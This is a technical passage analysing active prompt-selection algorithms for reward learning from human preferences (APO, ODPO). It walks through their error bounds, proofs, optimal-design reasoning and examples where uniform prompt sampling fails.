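Setting the bound equal to a target error ε and solving for T gives the number of labels needed, which is of order

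κd²S³/ε²,

again apart from logarithms. Halving the error takes four times as many labels, and so does doubling the number of features. The table shows what this expression gives for d = 10 and ε = 0.1, without the constant or the logarithms.

| S | κ | How often the worse response wins the most lopsided comparison | κd²S³/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 1 in 8 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 57 | 1 in 56 | 4.5 million |
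| 3 | 405 | 1 in 404 | 110 million |
| 5 | 22,028 | 1 in 22,000 | 28 billion |

The usual datasets are large enough only for the first row, and ten features is very few for a language model. The theorem is useful for understanding how the error shrinks and what it depends on, but not for deciding how many labels to buy.

But the dependence on κ is weaker than in some earlier work. Das and colleagues report that a method by Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), for reinforcement learning from preferences more generally, needs on the order of κ²d²/ε² queries.

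### The proof

The proof bounds the reward lost on any prompt x. Let z_x be the feature difference between the best response to x and the policy's response, so the loss is z_x·θ*. Let z_t be the feature difference that APO queried in round t.

1. **Greedy choice.** The policy picks the response with the highest reward under θ̄, so z_x·θ̄ ≤ 0. Subtracting this from the loss can only increase it, and therefore

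   z_x·θ* ≤ z_x·(θ* − θ̄) = (1/T) Σ_t z_x·(θ* − θ̂_t).

2. **Cauchy–Schwarz.** Each term in the sum is at most the width of z_x in round t, times the distance between θ* and θ̂_t measured by H_t. By the lemma, that distance is at most β_T in every round. The loss is therefore at most β_T times the average over rounds of √(z_xᵀH_t⁻¹z_x).

3. **The selection rule.** APO queried the widest comparison in the pool. The comparison z_x was also available, so its width in round t was no larger than that of z_t.

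4. **From H to V.** Every weight σ′ is at least 1/κ. If V_t has the regularizer κλ instead of λ, then H_t is at least V_t/κ in every direction, and the width of z_t under H_t is at most √κ·√(z_tᵀV_t⁻¹z_t).

5. **The elliptic potential bound.** Write w_t² for z_tᵀV_t⁻¹z_t. These squared widths add up to at most 2d log(1 + T/(λκd)). By Cauchy–Schwarz again, the average of w_t is at most √(2d log(1 + T/(λκd))/T).

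Multiplying β_T, √κ and the average from step 5 gives the theorem. The argument does not depend on which prompt was chosen at the start, so the bound holds for all prompts at once, including the worst.

The elliptic potential bound explains why the widths must shrink. Adding z_t z_tᵀ to V_t multiplies its determinant by exactly 1 + w_t². In the hand-worked example, the determinant is 1 at the start. It rises to 2 after a label on A at squared width 1, and to 2 × 1.68 = 3.36 after a label on B at squared width 0.68. Wide comparisons therefore make the determinant grow quickly. But T vectors of length at most L can't raise it above (κλ + TL²/d)^d, which for fixed d grows only as a power of T. Taking logarithms gives

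Σ_t log(1 + w_t²) ≤ d log(1 + TL²/(κλd)).

If every squared width w_t² is at most 1, then w_t² ≤ 2 log(1 + w_t²). This gives the bound in step 5 with an extra factor of L² inside the logarithm, which has little effect on the bound.

Das and colleagues state the bound without the condition on the squared widths. A regularizer κλ of at least L² would guarantee that condition, but L² can be 4, while κλ is only about 0.15 when S = 1. The first squared width can then be as large as 27. The flaw is easy to repair because no squared width can exceed L²/(κλ), so the inequality holds with a larger constant in place of 2. When the longest feature difference has length 2, the repair raises the theorem's bound by a factor of less than 2.5 for every S.

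The choice of prompts matters only at step 3, as in AE-Borda's proof. That step can fail under uniform sampling, and Das and colleagues construct a problem where it does.

Step 4 is often very loose because it treats every query as the most lopsided one possible. If the queries are nearly even, their weights are close to 0.25, and moving from H to V introduces a factor of about 2 instead of √κ. Stopping after step 3 gives a sharper bound: β_T times the average width of the comparisons APO queried, all of which APO already computes.

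### Is √κ unavoidable?

Das and colleagues conjecture that the factor √κ cannot be removed, because every algorithm must have a gap of order d√(κ/T) on some problem. They compare APO with algorithms for logistic bandits, a related problem with yes-or-no outcomes, where the best guarantees hardly depend on κ. Performance in that problem is usually measured by outcome probabilities, while APO's is measured by the reward itself, and at a lopsided comparison a tiny error in the probability corresponds to a large error in the reward. They acknowledge that the best possible dependence on κ is unknown.

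The lower bound they do prove, of order d/√T, does not depend on κ. In the problem used for the proof, each response is a corner of a d-dimensional cube, with coordinates of ±1/2, and each true weight is either 1/√T or −1/√T. The best response matches the sign of every weight, and each wrong sign lowers the reward by 1/√T. T labels are too few to reliably tell the two possible values of a weight apart, so any policy gets a constant fraction of the d signs wrong in expectation. But no reward difference in this problem exceeds d/√T, so once T is at least d², all differences are at most 1 and κ is only about 5. The proof therefore doesn't cover the case where κ is large.

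There is also some reason to doubt the conjecture, because a policy only has to pick the better response, which it can do without knowing the size of the reward difference. If one response's reward is higher than another's by 10, a single label has a 1 in 22,000 chance of favoring the wrong one. If the two rewards are nearly equal, each label is about as informative as a label can be, and picking the worse response loses little reward. So when labelers compare the relevant responses directly, a large κ shouldn't make the choice harder. This isn't a proof, because with shared features an algorithm infers most reward differences from other comparisons, in which one response may be far better than the other.

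A result from a related setting strengthens the doubt. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies algorithms whose prompts arrive at random from a fixed distribution. R_max is the width of the reward range, which is 2S in APO's notation, so e^(R_max) is roughly κ. All earlier guarantees in that setting grew exponentially with R_max, and Xie and colleagues (2024) had conjectured that this might be unavoidable.

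Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to always drawing the second response from a poor policy. The first response then wins nearly every time, even when it is far from the best. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, draws the second response from a fixed policy for a while, then replaces that policy with the one it has just learned and repeats the process. The second response therefore improves along with the first, and the comparisons stay informative.

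The key lemma applies when a response's reward exceeds its opponent's by at most 1. The gap between the best response's reward and this response's reward is then at most 20R_max times the gap between their probabilities of beating that opponent. The factor is linear in R_max instead of exponential, and the number of labels SE-POPO needs grows only polynomially with R_max.

Chen and colleagues also measure performance by real-valued rewards, so real-valued rewards alone can't force an exponential dependence. However, their guarantee is for the average gap, and their algorithm doesn't choose prompts, so their result doesn't settle the conjecture about the worst-prompt gap.

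### Is the bound better than AE-Borda's?

The bounds for APO and linear AE-Borda both shrink as d log T/√T but have different constants. AE-Borda's constant is proportional to L₁. Das and colleagues argue that L₁ is of order κ, so APO's bound has a factor of √κ where AE-Borda's has κ.

The example with gibberish opponents, where L₁ had to be at least 166, supports them. Its largest reward difference is 5.2, so κ is at least 183. If κ is 183, √κ is only about 14.

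But L₁ can also be smaller than √κ. Suppose a prompt has four responses with rewards 5, 4.8, 4.6 and −5. The response with reward −5 makes κ at least 22,000, so √κ is at least 148. L₁ is only about 19, because most opponents are good. APO's bound therefore has a better worst case than AE-Borda's but isn't better for every pool. It also has a factor of S^(3/2).

Das and colleagues claim a second advantage, that APO is measured against the response that beats every other one, whereas AE-Borda is measured against the response that does best against a random opponent. Under the Bradley-Terry model these are the same response, so the choice of benchmark gives APO no advantage.

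APO's clearer advantage is that its theorem assumes only a linear reward and nothing about the Borda function. Das and colleagues also provide a version, APO-Gen, for preferences that don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. When preferences do follow that model and the reward is linear, APO-Gen's bound is of order κd/√T, because its proof doesn't use the properties of σ that reduced κ to √κ in APO's bound.

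### The batch version

For language models, Das and colleagues use a simpler algorithm that sends B comparisons to the labelers at a time. It differs in several ways from the algorithm in the theorem.

| | APO in the theorem | Batch version |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix for the widths | H, weighted by predicted label variance | V, unweighted |
| Labels per round | 1 | B |
| Available comparisons | Every pair of responses to every prompt | A given list of pairs |
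| Estimate | Exact minimum of the log-loss | Gradient steps on the log-loss |
| Final weights | Average of all estimates | Last estimate |
| Policy | Response with the highest estimated reward | Language model trained by reinforcement learning on the estimated reward |

Replacing H with V saves computation and memory. Every new estimate changes the weights of all past comparisons in H, so the algorithm has to rebuild it each time. Updating V only requires adding one term per comparison.

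Das and colleagues add that the guarantee still holds after the replacement. When labels are collected one at a time and the estimates are exact, this can be checked by exchanging steps 3 and 4 of the proof. The width of z_x under H is at most √κ times its width under V, and the selection rule then bounds the width under V. Using the last estimate also preserves the guarantee in this case, because widths under V never increase, so the final width of z_x is no larger than the average width that the proof bounds. The theorem doesn't cover the other changes.

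The pseudocode has two consequences that Das and colleagues don't discuss. The first is that labels don't affect which comparisons the batch version chooses. V depends only on the feature differences of the comparisons already chosen, and the next choice depends only on V. A developer could therefore choose all T comparisons before hiring any labelers, then send them out together. The labels are used only to fit the reward. Since the V rule has the same guarantee as the H rule, the theorem shows no benefit from looking at the labels during collection.

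The second consequence is that a batch can contain near-duplicates. The algorithm computes all widths at the start of a batch, takes the B widest comparisons and only then updates V. It excludes pairs already in the batch, but not pairs that closely resemble them.

Suppose the hand-worked pool also contains a prompt D with feature difference (1, 0.05). At the start, D has a width slightly above 1, A and B have width 1, and C has width 0.5. A batch of two would contain D and A, which the tie rule selects over B, even though labels for D and A would give almost the same information. If the algorithm updated V after choosing D, A's width would fall to 0.71 and B's to 0.81, so it would choose B next.

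Larger batches can cause more harm. Suppose the pool has at least B near-identical comparisons along each of d orthogonal directions, and the length of the feature differences varies slightly between directions. The first batch would lie entirely along the direction with the longest differences, the second along the next longest, and so on. With fewer than d batches, some directions would get no labels, and the policy's choices would be arbitrary on prompts that depend on them.

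Updating V after every choice avoids this, and it doesn't require waiting for labels. The inverse matrix has a simple update,

V⁻¹ ← V⁻¹ − (V⁻¹z)(V⁻¹z)ᵀ/(1 + zᵀV⁻¹z),

which takes on the order of d² operations. The algorithm must then recompute the widths of the remaining comparisons before each choice instead of once per batch. With that change, the algorithm would cover all d directions in its first d choices, provided that λ is small.

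## Choosing all the prompts in advance by optimal design

The batch version of APO chooses comparisons from their features alone, so a developer could run all of it before collecting any labels. An algorithm that doesn't use labels doesn't need to pick comparisons one at a time. It can directly calculate how to divide the label budget among them, as Scheid and colleagues proposed in October 2024. Their algorithm, ODPO, applies optimal design, a branch of statistics about choosing experiments before running them. ODPO has five steps.

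1. Compute the feature difference z for every pair of responses to every prompt in the pool.
2. Find the share of the labels that each comparison should get.
3. Multiply each share by T and round up to a whole number of labels.
4. Collect all the labels, in any order, and fit the reward once.
5. For each prompt, pick the response with the highest estimated reward.

### Designs and leverage

A design π gives each feature difference z in the pool a share π(z) of the labels, and the shares add up to 1. Its average information matrix is

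V(π) = Σ π(z) zzᵀ,

and the leverage of a comparison is zᵀV(π)⁻¹z. If T labels follow the design, the squared width of z is at most its leverage divided by T. A comparison with high leverage is therefore one that the design covers poorly, and an optimal design makes the highest leverage in the pool as low as possible.

No design can bring the highest leverage below d. The average leverage, weighted by the design's own shares, is always

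Σ π(z) zᵀV(π)⁻¹z = trace(V(π)⁻¹V(π)) = d,

and a maximum can't be smaller than an average. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, from 1960, says that some design reaches d exactly, provided that the feature differences span all d dimensions. The same design also has the largest possible determinant of V(π), and it never needs more than d(d+1)/2 different comparisons. With ten features, 55 comparisons are enough for a pool of any size.

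Maximizing the determinant keeps the leverage of every comparison at or below d, because the derivative of log det V(π) with respect to the share π(z) is the leverage of z. If some comparison had leverage above d, moving a little weight to it from all the others would increase the determinant.

Geometrically, the points with leverage at most d under the optimal design form the smallest ellipsoid that is centered at the origin and contains every feature difference. The design selects only comparisons whose feature differences lie on the ellipsoid's surface for labeling.

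### A rare direction gets half the labels

Suppose a pool has 100 prompts with two responses each. The feature difference is (1, 0) for 99 of them and (0, 1) for the last. If the first direction gets a share p of the labels, the two leverages are 1/p and 1/(1 − p). The larger leverage is smallest at p = 1/2, where both equal 2, the number of dimensions. The last prompt therefore gets half of all the labels, no matter how many prompts share the first direction.

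With 200 labels, each direction gets 100 and both widths are about 0.10. Uniform prompt sampling would give the last prompt about two labels, for a width of 0.71. The developer can divide the first hundred labels among the 99 similar prompts in any way. The other hundred all go to one pair of responses. Because the Bradley–Terry model treats them as independent draws, the developer would have to ask many different people.

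The equal split is right only for a developer who wants to minimize the largest width. The split that minimizes the average squared width over the 100 prompts gives the last prompt about 9% of the labels.

ODPO also does not account for how much reward a wrong choice can lose. If the last prompt's feature difference were (0, 0.1), its leverage would still be 1/(1 − p), and the design would still give it half the labels. But if the weights have norm at most 1, the wrong choice on that prompt loses at most 0.1 in reward. The unweighted version of APO with λ = 1 would use about its first hundred labels on the other direction, because the regularizer already keeps the width of a short feature difference small.

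### From shares to label counts

Scheid and colleagues compute the shares with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. It starts from equal shares, finds the comparison with the highest leverage ℓ, and moves a fraction

γ = (ℓ/d − 1)/(ℓ − 1)

of the total weight to it, reducing all the existing shares in proportion. This fraction increases the determinant the most. The algorithm repeats the step until the highest leverage is at most (1 + ε)d, for some tolerance ε. In the example, equal weight on every prompt gives the two directions 0.99 and 0.01. The rare direction has leverage 100, so γ = 49/99, and a single step takes both shares to exactly one half.

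APO's unweighted rule does nearly the same thing. After t labels, one more label multiplies each comparison's share of the labels by t/(t + 1), then adds 1/(t + 1) to the share of the comparison with the largest width. Apart from the regularizer, this is a Frank–Wolfe step of size 1/(t + 1), so if APO updates V after every choice, its shares approach those of an optimal design. For prompts A, B and C, used earlier to illustrate APO, with feature differences (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 0.5), the optimal design assigns 16, 15 and 4 of every 35 labels, respectively. This design needs about 16% fewer labels than an equal split to reach the same largest width.

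In the published pseudocode, rounding up can produce far more than T labels. A Frank–Wolfe step shrinks shares but never reduces one to zero, so every comparison that starts with some weight keeps some and gets at least one label after rounding. For 10,000 prompts with four responses each, that can mean 60,000 labels even if T is 1,000. Starting from a small, well-chosen set of comparisons avoids this. The highest leverage then falls below 2d after a number of steps of order d log log d, and only about that many comparisons have any weight.

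### The error bound

Theorem 1 assumes that T is at least d² and that the shares come from a design with highest leverage at most (1 + ε)d. With probability at least 1 − δ, the worst-prompt gap is then at most

20(1 + ε)·√(d/T)·( √(2 log(1/δ) + d log[(dλ + 4T)/(dλ^(1/d))]) + √λ ).

The proof starts like APO's, bounding the loss by the estimate's error times a width, but it is shorter. The design keeps the largest width below √((1 + ε)d/T), and the rest of the formula bounds the error. APO does not directly limit the largest width, so its proof bounds the average width over rounds, which adds a factor of √(log T). For fixed κ, ODPO's bound is therefore of order d√(log T/T), and APO's of order d log T/√T.

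The denominator in the logarithm should be dλ instead of dλ^(1/d), because the determinant of λI is λ^d. This correction raises the bound slightly but doesn't change the rate.

Corollary 1 sets ε = 1/2 and λ = 1/d and bounds the expected gap by

30·(d + 2)/√T·√(log[(4T + 1)/d^(1−1/d)]) + 31/√T.

For d = 16, this bound falls below 1 only at about 4.2 million labels, or about 5 million with the logarithm corrected. Feature vectors and weights have length at most 1, so the gap can never exceed 2. With fewer than about 940,000 labels, the bound is above 2 and therefore uninformative. The condition T ≥ d² is also hard to meet. Scheid and colleagues suggest taking features from an encoder such as BERT, whose standard version produces 768 of them. T would then have to be at least 589,824, several times the size of the largest datasets they call usual.

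The limit on the length of θ* also keeps κ to about 9.5, so κ appears in the bound only as part of a constant. The proof rounds 9.5 up to 10 and doubles it to get the constant 20. If θ* could have norm 5, the 10 would become 22,028. APO's bound grows only with √κ, but this difference comes from the proof, not from choosing the prompts in advance. Using Das and colleagues' confidence bound with ODPO's design would also give √κ.

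### A lower bound that covers every algorithm

Is d/√T the best possible rate? Scheid and colleagues' Theorem 3 says that it is, up to constants and logarithms. If d ≥ 16 and T ≥ d², then for any algorithm there is a pool and a θ* for which the expected worst-prompt gap is at least

d·e⁻⁵/(4√T).

The hard problem is a rescaled version of Das and colleagues' cube, with features of ±1/√d and true weights of ±√(d/T), so each wrong sign lowers the reward by 2/√T. It needs only one prompt, with a response at every corner of the cube. The proof that T labels are too few to learn the signs has four steps.

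1. Take two weight vectors that differ only in the sign of weight i. For any pair of responses, switching from one vector to the other changes the reward difference by at most 4/√T.
2. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how well data can tell two hypotheses apart. When a reward difference changes by Δ, the divergence for one label is at most Δ²/8, which here is at most 2/T. Over T labels, the total is at most 2.
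3. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, the probabilities of getting sign i wrong under the two vectors add up to at least e⁻²/2.
4. Averaged over all 2^d weight vectors, each sign is therefore wrong with probability at least e⁻²/4, or about 3.4%. At least one weight vector must have an expected 0.034d wrong signs or more.

Multiplying by the loss per wrong sign gives a gap of at least d·e⁻²/(2√T), about 40 times the figure in the theorem. Scheid and colleagues use a cruder inequality at step 2, which holds only when reward differences are at most 1/2. Reward differences in this problem can be as large as 2d/√T, so the published proof requires T ≥ 16d² instead of T ≥ d². Using the bound Δ²/8, which has no such restriction, repairs the proof and strengthens the result.

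The proof covers algorithms that use earlier labels to choose later pairs, although ODPO doesn't. The total divergence is the sum of the expected divergences of the individual labels, even when the algorithm chooses pairs this way. Each label contributes at most 2/T, whichever pair the algorithm chooses. Waiting for labels before choosing pairs therefore can't improve the worst-case rate in d and T by more than the √(log T) factor between the upper and lower bounds. It might still improve the dependence on κ, which is at most 9.5 in this problem.

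Because of their constants, the upper and lower bounds are much further apart than one would expect from their rates. At 4.2 million labels and d = 16, the upper bound is 1 and the published lower bound is 0.000013. Even the stronger lower bound differs from the upper bound by a factor of nearly 2,000. An algorithm could therefore be many times better than ODPO without contradicting either theorem.

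The lower bound also can't show how much choosing prompts helps, because it uses only one prompt. Uniform prompt sampling therefore faces the same limit as ODPO. The difficulty comes entirely from the number of responses, which is 65,536 for d = 16. Scheid and colleagues say that real datasets have at most a few dozen responses per prompt.

With so few responses, a fixed plan may do better than d/√T. If the feedback is numerical and the choice of comparisons doesn't depend on the answers, then with high probability the error on each of the L comparisons in the pool is at most its width times a factor of order √(log L). ODPO's theorem has a factor of order √(d log T) instead. With 60,000 comparisons and d = 768 features, log L is about 11, so the gap would be several times smaller. A similar bound probably holds for preference labels once there are enough of them, but Theorem 1 does not prove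 it.

### Planning ahead or using earlier labels

Scheid and colleagues' main practical argument for ODPO is that it suits labelers who work in batches. It still requires control over the prompts, and Scheid and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a small worst-prompt gap if prompts arrive in an order it doesn't choose.

But a developer can collect labels in batches and still learn from them. Scheid and colleagues describe an intermediate scheme in which the developer sends out one batch, waits for all its labels and uses them to plan the next. With a batch size of T, this scheme is ODPO. With a batch size of 1, the developer waits for each label before choosing the next prompt.

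Earlier labels are useful because the information in a comparison depends on the unknown reward, which those labels help estimate. One label adds σ′(z·θ*)zzᵀ to the information matrix, but ODPO leaves out the weight σ′. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) object in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, because of this omission, ODPO's design is not guaranteed to be optimal under the Bradley–Terry model.

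Their objection matters most when rewards vary widely. Suppose there is one feature with true weight 4, and the pool contains two comparisons, with z = 2 and z = 0.5. ODPO gives every label to the first because its z is larger. Its reward difference is 8, so the labeler almost always picks the better response, and one label provides information z²σ′(8) = 0.0013. The second comparison has a reward difference of 2 and provides information 0.026, about 20 times as much. In *Active Reward Modeling*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) also recommend pairs with moderate reward differences, balanced against coverage of the feature space.

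The loss is modest within the unit ball that Scheid and colleagues assume. The weights lie between 0.105 and 0.25, so ODPO's largest squared width under the weighted matrix is at most 2.4 times the smallest that any design could achieve, and the developer would need at most 2.4 times as many labels. If the reward model's weight vector can have norm 5, the factor rises to about 5,500.

Liu and colleagues' algorithm selects comparisons in batches and adapts to the labels already collected. They prove that, as the number of labels grows, the determinant of their estimate's covariance matrix becomes as small as any design can make it. The algorithm also chooses which labeler to ask, since some people judge certain subjects more reliably than others. The first batch still has to be chosen without labels, and an optimal design computed from the features is a reasonable way to choose it.

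## Problems on which prompts drawn at random fail

The lower bounds so far apply to every way of choosing prompts. Das and colleagues also prove one for uniform sampling alone, which they believe is the first of its kind. This bound, Theorem 1 in the conference paper, applies to a learner that draws each prompt uniformly from the pool, picks two responses to it, fits the reward by maximum likelihood and then follows the estimate. When T is far smaller than N, there is a problem on which, with high probability, this learner's worst-prompt gap is at least a constant.

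### One rare prompt in a large pool

Every prompt in the problem has two responses, a and a′. The pool contains N − 1 common prompts, which all have the same feature difference, and one rare prompt:

- z = (1, 0) for each common prompt,
- z = (−1/2, √3/2) for the rare prompt.

Both arrows have length 1, and the angle between them is 120°. The true weights point exactly halfway between them:

θ* = α(1/2, √3/2), where α = 2 log(N − 1).

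The reward difference then equals α/2 = log(N − 1) on every prompt, so a is always the better response. The labeler picks it with probability σ(log(N − 1)) = 1 − 1/N.

The proof that the learner gets the rare prompt wrong has four steps.

1. Each draw misses the rare prompt with probability 1 − 1/N, so all T draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^T, which is at least 1 − T/N.
2. Each label favors a with probability 1 − 1/N, so all T labels favor a with probability at least 1 − T/N.
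3. Both events happen together with probability at least 1 − 2T/N. In that case the log-loss is −T log σ(θ₁), where θ₁ is the first coordinate of θ. It falls as θ₁ grows, so among vectors of norm at most S the minimum is at θ̂ = (S, 0).
4. This estimate puts the reward difference on the rare prompt at −S/2. The policy therefore picks a′ there and loses log(N − 1).

With N = 10,000 and T = 500, the learner fails with probability at least 0.90. When it fails, its gap on the worst prompt is log 9,999, or about 9.2. Its average gap over the pool is only about 0.0009, because the policy picks the better response on the other 9,999 prompts.

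The labels on common prompts push the learner's estimate for the rare prompt in the wrong direction. The same geometry arises with three kinds of response, such as direct answers, hedged answers and refusals, with one feature for each kind. Common prompts offer a direct answer or a hedged one, and the rare prompt offers a hedged answer or a refusal. Suppose people like direct answers best and refusals least. Hedged answers lose in all 500 labels on common prompts, so the learner gives them a negative reward. Refusals never appear in those labels, so their reward stays at zero. The learner therefore wrongly ranks the refusal above the hedged answer on the rare prompt. If the angle between the two arrows were less than 90°, the common labels would have pushed the estimate in the right direction.

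A better estimator wouldn't solve the problem. A second weight vector, α(1/2, −√3/2), gives the same reward difference as the first on common prompts but makes a′ better by α on the rare prompt. Labels on common prompts therefore can't be used to tell the two vectors apart. If the draws miss the rare prompt, any learner picks the wrong response to it with probability at least 1/2 under at least one of the vectors. With 500 draws from 10,000 prompts, the chance of missing it is 95%, so every learner picks the wrong response to it at least 47% of the time under at least one of the vectors.

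### How many labels uniform sampling needs

Das and colleagues conclude that a uniform learner's performance may not improve as its budget grows. In this problem, that is true only while T is far below N, because one label on the rare prompt usually corrects the learner's mistake. When S = α, one correct label on the rare prompt, alongside 499 correct labels on common prompts, changes that prompt's estimated reward difference from −9.2 to about 6.

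The table shows how the error falls for N = 10,000 with a tiny penalty on the length of θ. When a few common labels favor a′, many vectors fit the labels equally well, and the penalty selects the one whose second coordinate is zero. That vector still gets the rare prompt wrong, so the learner fails almost exactly when the rare prompt has no label.

| Labels | Chance that the rare prompt has no label | Expected worst-prompt gap | Expected average gap |
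|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 8.8 | 0.0009 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 3.4 | 0.0003 |
| 23,000 | 10% | 0.9 | 0.00009 |
| 50,000 | 0.7% | 0.06 | 0.000006 |

The introduction to the conference paper states that drawing prompts at random fails with high probability whenever the budget T is smaller than the number of prompts N. The second row shows that this claim is too broad. The theorem correctly requires T to be far smaller than N.

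### APO on the same pool

Before the first label, H is λI and every feature difference has length 1, so all 10,000 prompts tie. APO may start with either type. Suppose the first label adds weight w to H in the direction of the prompt it came from. The squared width of that type falls from 1/λ to

1/(λ + w),

while the squared width of the other type falls only to

(1/λ)·(1 − w/(4(λ + w))).

The factor of 4 appears because the squared cosine of 120° is 1/4. The second expression is larger for every positive w, so APO queries the other type next. Under the unweighted matrix with λ = 1, for example, the two widths would be 0.71 and 0.94.

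After two queries APO has one label of each type, and with probability 0.9998 both favor a. In that case the log-loss is symmetric in the two arrows, so its minimizer among vectors of norm at most S lies halfway between them, at S(1/2, √3/2). This estimate has the same direction as θ*, so it ranks the responses to every prompt correctly.

APO's policy uses the average of its estimates, including the misleading one it made after a single label. Despite that estimate, if all the labels favor a, the average gives the right ranking for any budget from 4 to 500. The chance that 500 labels all favor a is about 95%. So APO succeeds with high probability on a problem where uniform sampling fails with high probability. Uniform sampling would need about 23,000 labels just to have a 90% chance of drawing the rare prompt.

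This success doesn't depend on learning from labels during collection. An optimal design, which uses only the features, would give half the labels to the rare prompt. A cruder method would be to remove prompts with duplicate feature differences and sample uniformly from the two that remain, which would almost certainly label both. Real feature differences are rarely identical, but grouping similar prompts and sampling evenly from the groups would have much the same effect. The example therefore strongly supports covering every direction, but gives less support to any particular measure of uncertainty.

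### APO's theorem does not prove this advantage

One might expect the two theorems in the paper to combine into a proof that APO beats uniform sampling on this problem. They don't, because the bound on APO's gap grows with √κ, and κ is enormous here. The norm limit S has to be at least α, which is about 18.4. The largest reward difference that the norm limit allows is therefore at least α, and

κ ≥ e^α + 2 + e^(−α) ≈ (N − 1)²,

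or about 100 million. With d = 2 and T = 500, the factor √(κd/T) in the bound is about 630. No policy can lose more than 9.2 on any prompt in this pool, so the bound is useless, even before its other factors make it larger. The factor √(κd/T) alone falls below 9.2 only after about 2.4 million labels, by which time uniform sampling would have labeled the rare prompt about 240 times.

The theorem is so loose here because its proof controls the error in the size of each reward difference, while the policy depends only on the signs. After two labels the estimate has length S whatever the true length is, so if S were twice α, every estimated reward difference would be twice the true one, and the policy would still be perfect. This problem therefore has a huge κ but is easy for an algorithm that chooses its prompts. That doesn't refute Das and colleagues' conjecture about √κ, which concerns the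 worst case.

The theorem does prove an advantage on a milder version of the problem. Set α = 1 and S = 1, so the reward difference is 0.5 on every prompt and κ is only about 5. APO's bound doesn't depend on N, so we can first choose T large enough to bring it below 0.5. On this pool the policy loses either 0 or 0.5 on each prompt, so a bound below 0.5 means it loses nothing. Then let N be 100 times T. Uniform sampling misses the rare prompt with probability at least 0.99, and when that happens, a learner with a tiny penalty on the length of θ almost always loses 0.5.

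The argument requires a pool whose size depends on the theorem's unspecified constant and may be far larger than any real pool. But it shows that uniform sampling can fail without large rewards. Das and colleagues use large rewards to make all the labels agree, which leaves only one maximum-likelihood estimate of norm at most S.

### How unusual is the example?

The original problem differs from real preference data most obviously in its rewards, which grow with the size of the pool. At N = 10,000, two labelers would agree on any comparison 99.98% of the time, whereas researchers in the summarization project described earlier agreed with one another 73% of the time. The milder version avoids such high agreement, since its labelers pick the better response 62% of the time.

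The rare direction also belongs to a single prompt. If 100 of the 10,000 prompts shared it, 500 uniform draws would miss all of them with probability only 0.7%. If a fraction p of the pool shares the direction, the average loss over the pool from missing it is about 9.2p, and the chance that T uniform draws miss it is (1 − p)^T. For T = 500, the product of the two is at most about 0.007 for any p, because a larger p increases the loss but makes a miss less likely.

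A budget well below the number of prompts is more realistic. The released data from the summarization project contained about half as many comparisons as the filtered pool had posts. At that ratio, uniform draws with replacement have a 59% chance of missing any given prompt. The example also includes a prompt whose answer can't be worked out from the labels on the others. Such a prompt is less likely when there are few features and the pool is varied.

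There is also a technical flaw. APO's theorem assumes that the coordinates of θ* sum to zero, and those of α(1/2, √3/2) don't. In two dimensions, the only vectors that satisfy the condition are multiples of (1, −1), so the example doesn't fit there. It does fit in three. The version with direct answers, hedged answers and refusals uses

- z = (1, −1, 0)/√2 for each common prompt,
- z = (0, 1, −1)/√2 for the rare prompt,
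- θ* = α(1, 0, −1)/√2.

The lengths and angles are the same as before, so the calculations of the learners' behavior still apply. Only d changes, from 2 to 3, which raises √(κd/T) from about 630 to about 770.

### Prompts supplied by an adversary

A developer who labels prompts as users send them has even less control than one who samples from a pool. Scheid and colleagues study this case in their Theorem 2, where prompts arrive one at a time and the algorithm chooses only which two responses to show the labeler. It collects one label per prompt, so N equals T. They make no assumption about where the prompts come from, so an adversary may supply them. By Theorem 2, for some sequence of prompts, no algorithm can guarantee a worst-prompt gap below a fixed positive constant, however large T is.

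The sequence needs only two features and two responses per prompt. The responses have feature vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) for the first T − 1 prompts, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) for the last. The true weight vector is either (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the algorithm isn't told which.

Every response to the first T − 1 prompts has reward zero. Labels on these prompts are fair coin flips under both weight vectors, so they provide no information. On the last prompt the two rewards differ by 2, and the algorithm gets one label to tell which response is better. That label is wrong with probability σ(−2), or about 0.12. The algorithm can do no better than follow it, which gives an expected gap of about 0.24.

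The published proof instead uses the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which gives a lower bound of e^(−c)/2 for an unspecified constant c. Setting c to the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the last label, about 1.52, gives a bound of about 0.11. Scheid and colleagues state the theorem for the gap itself, but their proof bounds its expected value. In each run the gap is either 0 or 2, and an algorithm that follows the last label has a gap of 0 about 88% of the time.

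Each prompt has only one pair of responses to compare, so choosing responses by width can't help, but choosing prompts helps a great deal. A developer who sent the last prompt to nine labelers and followed the majority would have an expected gap of about 0.004.

The algorithm fails in this example because the informative prompt appears only once, however long the sequence is. That prompt doesn't need to come last, since a single label on it is equally useful at any point. The adversary doesn't need to react to the algorithm or know the true weights.

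The theorem doesn't apply to independent draws from a fixed pool, because the adversary builds a new sequence for each label budget T, in which the informative prompt makes up 1/T of the total. In a fixed pool of N prompts, its share stays at 1/N, so the expected number of labels on it is T/N, which grows with the budget. With 10,000 prompts and 100,000 labels, it gets ten labels on average, and the chance that it gets none is less than 1 in 20,000. As T grows, the worst-prompt gap on this problem tends to zero.

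If the pool grows with the budget, random draws can do worse than the adversary's sequence. With N = T and both large, uniform sampling with replacement misses the informative prompt 37% of the time, leaving the learner to guess. Its expected gap is about 0.5, compared with 0.24 for the adversary's sequence, which always includes that prompt once.

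## What uniform prompt sampling can guarantee

With a large enough budget, uniform sampling gives every prompt in a fixed pool some labels. Its accuracy then depends on leverage, which measures how poorly a sampling scheme covers a comparison. The largest leverage in the pool determines the guarantee for the worst prompt, and the average leverage determines the guarantee for the average gap.

### The worst prompt

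Suppose each prompt x has one fixed pair of responses with feature difference z_x. Uniform sampling gives each pair a share 1/N of the labels, so its average information matrix is

V̄ = (1/N) Σ_x z_x z_xᵀ,

and the leverage of prompt x is ℓ_x = z_xᵀV̄⁻¹z_x. Let ℓ_max be the largest leverage in the pool. A bound on the reward lost at x takes four steps.

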